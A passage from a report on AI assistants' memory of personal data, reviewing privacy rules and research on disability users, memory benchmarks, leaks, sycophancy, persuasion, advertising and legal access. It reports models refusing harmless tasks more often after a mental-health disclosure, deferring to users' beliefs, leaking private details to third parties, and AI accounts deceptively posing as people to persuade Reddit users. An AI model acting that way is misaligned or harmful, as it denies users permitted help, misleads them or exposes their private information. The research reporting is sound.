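Colorado's rule has the best balance for an assistant's memory, mainly because of the 24-hour exception. The system could draw the inference, ask Dana whether to remember it, and delete it within 24 hours if she refused or ignored the question. In the invented figures, about 120 of 10,000 users both keep Friday evenings free and ask for kosher caterers, and the company would ask only them. About 30 of them would not be observant and could say no.

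This use of the exception is untested, and it may not meet the condition that the purpose be obvious to a reasonable consumer. A scheduling tool that asked about religion would unsettle some people even if it deleted its guess the next day. The company could avoid that by asking only about Fridays.

Colorado's rule lets the company keep the messages it used to make an inference, even after it deletes the inference. The rule would work better if the company also recorded Dana's refusal and deleted her old chats after a fixed period, unless she chose to keep them.

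## What harm and benefit come from using the profile

Most laws restrict sensitive profiles because of what someone might do with them. Researchers have begun to measure how AI assistants use these profiles, and the clearest benefit so far is for disabled users.

### Telling an assistant once

Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Seven welcomed the assistants' memory because it spared them from explaining their disability or their body again. One wheelchair user had received suggestions for accessible outings from ChatGPT without having to remind it. A blind participant had a smart speaker that kept describing the television in visual terms. This participant was about to pay for ChatGPT and did not want to "keep reminding" it.

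The interviews show what people gain, but not how much time they save or how many disabled users would agree. Several participants worked in technology, so they may handle these tools better than most people.

Remembering a disability did not always help. Five participants said an assistant had ignored a physical limit they had told it about. One, who has muscular dystrophy, mentioned feeling unwell, and the assistant suggested a walk. Another, who cannot stand, had named a condition and expected the assistant to know what it involved, but it warned them not to stand up too quickly. Six participants first described telling an assistant what they needed, such as text without extra asterisks, rather than what condition they had. That is consistent with storing Dana's instruction without the reason, though assistants sometimes failed to follow written instructions too.

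Newer models can use a stored fact when a question plainly depends on it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 100 invented cases of this kind. The median model failed to use all the relevant facts in 16.5 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 2 per cent.

### Five days of relationship advice

It is less clear that a profile improves advice about feelings and relationships. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots. One remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long personal questionnaire, and the third had no personal information. Participants talked to their chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

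How useful and competent people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how much people disclosed and how they received advice, and the effects differed between the two methods. The researchers had planned for about 1,140 participants, enough to detect moderate effects, so they could have missed smaller benefits. They also excluded people who left unusually many survey questions blank, so the results provide little evidence about users who prefer to reveal nothing.

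In an earlier trial that Akbulut and colleagues describe, access to past chats had no effect on users' social and emotional health, but it made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

None of these studies isolated the value of knowing a user's faith, so any benefit there is plausible but unmeasured.

### One sentence about mental health

A profile can also make an assistant less willing to help. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested eight models as agents, which complete tasks in several steps using tools such as search. The 176 tasks came in malicious and harmless versions. Some requests began with a short introduction from a project coordinator who likes films and travel, and others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that introduction.

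The table shows how often five of the models refused the harmless tasks.

| Model | No introduction | Introduction | Introduction and mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

More than half of the increase for Opus 4.5 came from the harmless introduction. On the harmless tasks, the extra sentence made no statistically reliable difference once Yildirim corrected for testing eight models at once.

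Yildirim then tested "I have a physical disability" and "I have a chronic health condition" on three of the models. Neither sentence reliably changed how well the models completed harmless tasks. The mental health sentence lowered the scores of DeepSeek 3.2 by 3.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 5.0 points. These drops remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but the same drops had not in the eight-model analysis, where the correction was stricter because it covered more tests. When Yildirim compared the health sentences directly with one another on the harmless tasks, only one of the six comparisons involving mental health showed a reliable difference in scores. On the malicious tasks, mentioning a physical disability made DeepSeek 3.2 less likely to comply.

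The study therefore offers some evidence that models react to mental health in particular, but the contrast with physical disability is weaker than it looks. The study's harmless tasks also resembled malicious ones, so an assistant would probably refuse to plan Dana's week far less often than models refused those tasks. If it did become more cautious because her profile said "is depressed", she would see the refusal but not the reason for it. Yildirim could not tell whether such caution comes from stigma learned from training data or from a safeguard that treats the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability.

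### Facts that turn up in the wrong conversation

Taheri and colleagues interviewed several people who had seen stored facts reappear where they were no use. One had mentioned to an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, though no caregiver was there at that hour. Another researched topics for clients, and an assistant began to list the clients' organisations as the participant's workplaces.

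To test for such errors, Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 200 cases, each giving a model a list of facts about a user and a question that could be answered without the facts from other areas of the user's life. For the median model, an irrelevant fact distorted the answer in 53 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 91 per cent for a version of Qwen3.

Typical users would see fewer errors than the failure rate suggests, because the researchers used a search program to find cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. If 53 per cent of cases fail, between 22 and 53 per cent of single answers are bad. The lower figure assumes that every case is equally difficult, and the higher one assumes that each case produces either three bad answers or none. Failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers swapped the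 lists of stored facts between cases, which shows that those facts caused much of the problem.

They also tested filters that pass only some stored facts to the model. A strict filter stopped the leaks, but it also removed most of the benefit of memory:

| Filter | Irrelevant fact distorted the answer | Useful fact missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | About 20% |
| Only facts closely similar in wording or meaning to the question | 0% | 97% |
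| A second model chooses the facts | 31% | 27% |

The strict filter would probably leave out the fact that Dana uses a screen reader when she asked about a chart, because the question and the stored fact have little in common. Her standing instruction to describe images would need to bypass the filter.

### Messages to other people

Leaks matter more when the assistant writes to someone other than the user. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models against Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The test used ten invented people with an average of 147 personal details each. Eight models wrote messages on their behalf to recipients such as doctors, landlords and employers.

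The researchers ran each task five times and counted a detail as leaked if it appeared even once where it did not belong. They also measured how many of the necessary details each message included, since a model that shared nothing would never leak.

| Model | Details leaked at least once | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
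| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5 leaked 0.1 per cent of the details after one task, 9.6 per cent after 40, and 25.1 per cent when it attempted every task five times. Small risks also add up for a real user. If each email that Dana's assistant wrote had a 1 per cent chance of mentioning her brother's drinking, there would be about a 33 per cent chance that at least one of 40 emails mentioned it.

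The models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared most of the financial details the office needed and some the office didn't need. Instructions to protect privacy made models share too little or too much, so telling the assistant to be discreet may not protect Dana's brother.

The researchers used GPT-5 to decide which details belonged in which message. It judged each detail from the viewpoints of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the unanimous answers. This removed doubtful cases, but it may have favoured GPT-5, which was then tested against its own judgements. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

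In Jarin and colleagues' test, commercial assistants also disclosed stored facts to email recipients. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that agents with memory broke more rules than agents without it, and that the gap grew with use. The increase was most closely associated with how widely a system searched its memory and how much it summarised what it stored.

Training can reduce the leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26 per cent of details after 48 tasks from *CIMemories*. After training taught it to judge which details suit each setting, the rate stayed below 5 per cent.

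### Agreeing too readily

A model given a user's opinions may agree with them when it should not, which researchers call sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues asked models 200 questions that called for an objective answer, with the user's beliefs, identity or claimed expertise among the stored facts. The median model deferred to the user in 97 per cent of cases. Failure rates ranged from about 89 per cent on health to almost 99 per cent on money, and fell substantially without the stored facts.

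In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, and labelled the claims in each so that agreeing with a sound claim did not count as a fault. Adding a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

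*PersistBench* reports how often models fail in cases selected because they cause failures, while Meta's researchers measured how much a profile adds. Their 7-point increase is therefore a better guide to the effect of memory, though their test messages were also written to elicit failures. The researchers also found that an earlier conversation with a different invented person increased inappropriate agreement, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. Personal conversation seems to make models more agreeable, whether or not the details fit the user.

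If Dana asks whether she should resign, an assistant that remembers her late-night message may be too quick to encourage her. That harm is plausible, but neither study followed real users to see what they did next.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide, allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT stored details of his personality and beliefs in its memory and used them to keep him engaged. Ireri (2025) reports their claim in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* and notes that it is difficult to establish a definite causal link between memory and such harm.

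### An experiment on people who had not agreed

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. According to their unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), for one group of replies a model read up to 100 of a user's latest posts and comments and inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Other models then wrote 16 possible replies, and another picked the best.

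Ethnicity and political opinions are on the GDPR's list of special categories, and users had no chance to refuse the profiling.

| Author of the reply | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with inferred traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI without personal data | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments from the forum | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

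Using inferred traits raised the success rate of the AI replies by 1.2 percentage points. The analysis covered 478 posts, so if the three AI groups were about the same size, the difference is roughly two posts and could easily be chance. Even without personal data, AI replies were about six times as successful as human comments, yet Ireri cites the experiment as evidence that personalisation greatly increases persuasion, with personalised messages up to six times as persuasive as human ones.

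The comparison with human users also has weaknesses. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that users later deleted, and the remaining posts may differ from the deleted ones. The human figure comes from ordinary comments, while each AI reply had been chosen over 15 alternatives.

The experiment caused an outcry when the forum's moderators revealed it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the AI accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, says the ethics board had approved arguments based on values, but the team never sought approval for replies tailored to guessed traits. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit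 draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but the lead researcher received a warning. The team decided not to publish the results, according to The Decoder.

Users lost control over their information even though the information barely changed the outcome. A rule that required proof of successful manipulation would not have covered this harm.

### How much personal data adds to persuasion

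A much larger study also found that giving AI models personal data made them only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.3 points, while giving them personal data added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also attributes AI's advantage over expert human persuaders to supplying more information more quickly.

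Other experiments have found larger effects from personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it knew demographic facts about its opponent. Akbulut and colleagues cite work in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles made them more willing to pay or donate. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies, and appeals personalised for the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones in both. A false entry in a profile can therefore make a message less persuasive.

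The models in the large political study were given people's opinions on the issue, their reasons and nine demographic and political facts, but no record of months of private conversation, so the study does not establish what effect an assistant's memory could have. A survey of political opinions also cannot measure how much a profile would help a fraudster. Fraud remains a plausible harm, and small average effects on opinion are no reason to dismiss it.

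### Advertising

Companies that sell advertising have a reason to use what people tell their assistants. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI are exploring advertising on their chatbots in different ways. Their stated limits apply at different points.

Meta says it can use interactions with Meta AI to personalise content and advertisements across its services. According to Axios, Meta says it excludes chats on sensitive subjects, such as religion, health or politics, from its ad targeting. When OpenAI announced its plans for advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that advertisements would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics, and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. OpenAI says in its privacy policy for Europe that it asks for consent to personalise advertising. Google has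 long said in its privacy policy that it does not personalise advertisements based on sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health.

Meta limits which conversations may influence advertisements, OpenAI limits where advertisements appear, and Google limits the categories used to choose them. Dana's search for kosher caterers could fall outside all three limits. Meta might classify it as a conversation about food, OpenAI might show an advertisement beside it, and Google might record an interest in catering. Her worries about her brother are even less clearly protected, because none of the companies mentions family relationships in these statements.

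Meta's promise is also limited to advertisements. A conversation about depression could still influence the content Meta recommends, unless another rule prevents this. In the EU, Meta would normally need explicit consent for that use as well.

Advertising based on private chats could plausibly harm users, and advertising based on other data shows how. In the case noyb described, advertising systems kept showing baby products to a woman who had lost her pregnancy. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Axios that a system that knows more about a user can ask for increasingly private details in a way that feels natural. She expects companies to find it hard to resist making money from the answers.

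### Courts, employers and relatives

Courts have already obtained access to people's conversations with assistants. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. The order covered millions of people who had no part in the dispute, and it lasted until that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. In October 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles cited a suspect's ChatGPT prompts when they charged him with starting a fire.

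These cases concerned chats, not saved profiles. A profile could be more convenient for an investigator because it condenses months of conversation into a page, but it would be weaker evidence if it mixed the person's words with the system's guesses.

The evidence about employers is much thinner. One participant in the interviews by Taheri and colleagues was quickly rejected for an internship at the company behind an assistant they used, and wondered whether the company had read their messages about their disability. Nothing in the account shows that it had. Other research that Taheri and colleagues cite found that GPT-based screening of job applications penalised disability-related credentials, so mentioning a disability in an application letter could lead to a rejection even if no employer ever saw the profile.

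People outside the company can also react badly to a disclosure. A blind participant said that taxi drivers had cancelled after learning that the passenger could not see them. If Dana's assistant told a taxi driver about her screen reader when booking, the driver could cancel too. The assistant could instead ask the driver to call her name on arrival, without giving a reason.

Relatives usually gain access through a shared account or after a death. Adam Raine's parents read his conversations after he died and based their lawsuit on them. Such access can be useful even if the person who died never wanted anyone to read the chats.

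People sometimes share accounts because of cost. One blind participant used a sibling's paid ChatGPT account because the free version kept losing the participant's earlier information. In a shared account, each sibling may be able to read what the other has written, and the assistant may attribute one sibling's illness or beliefs to the other.
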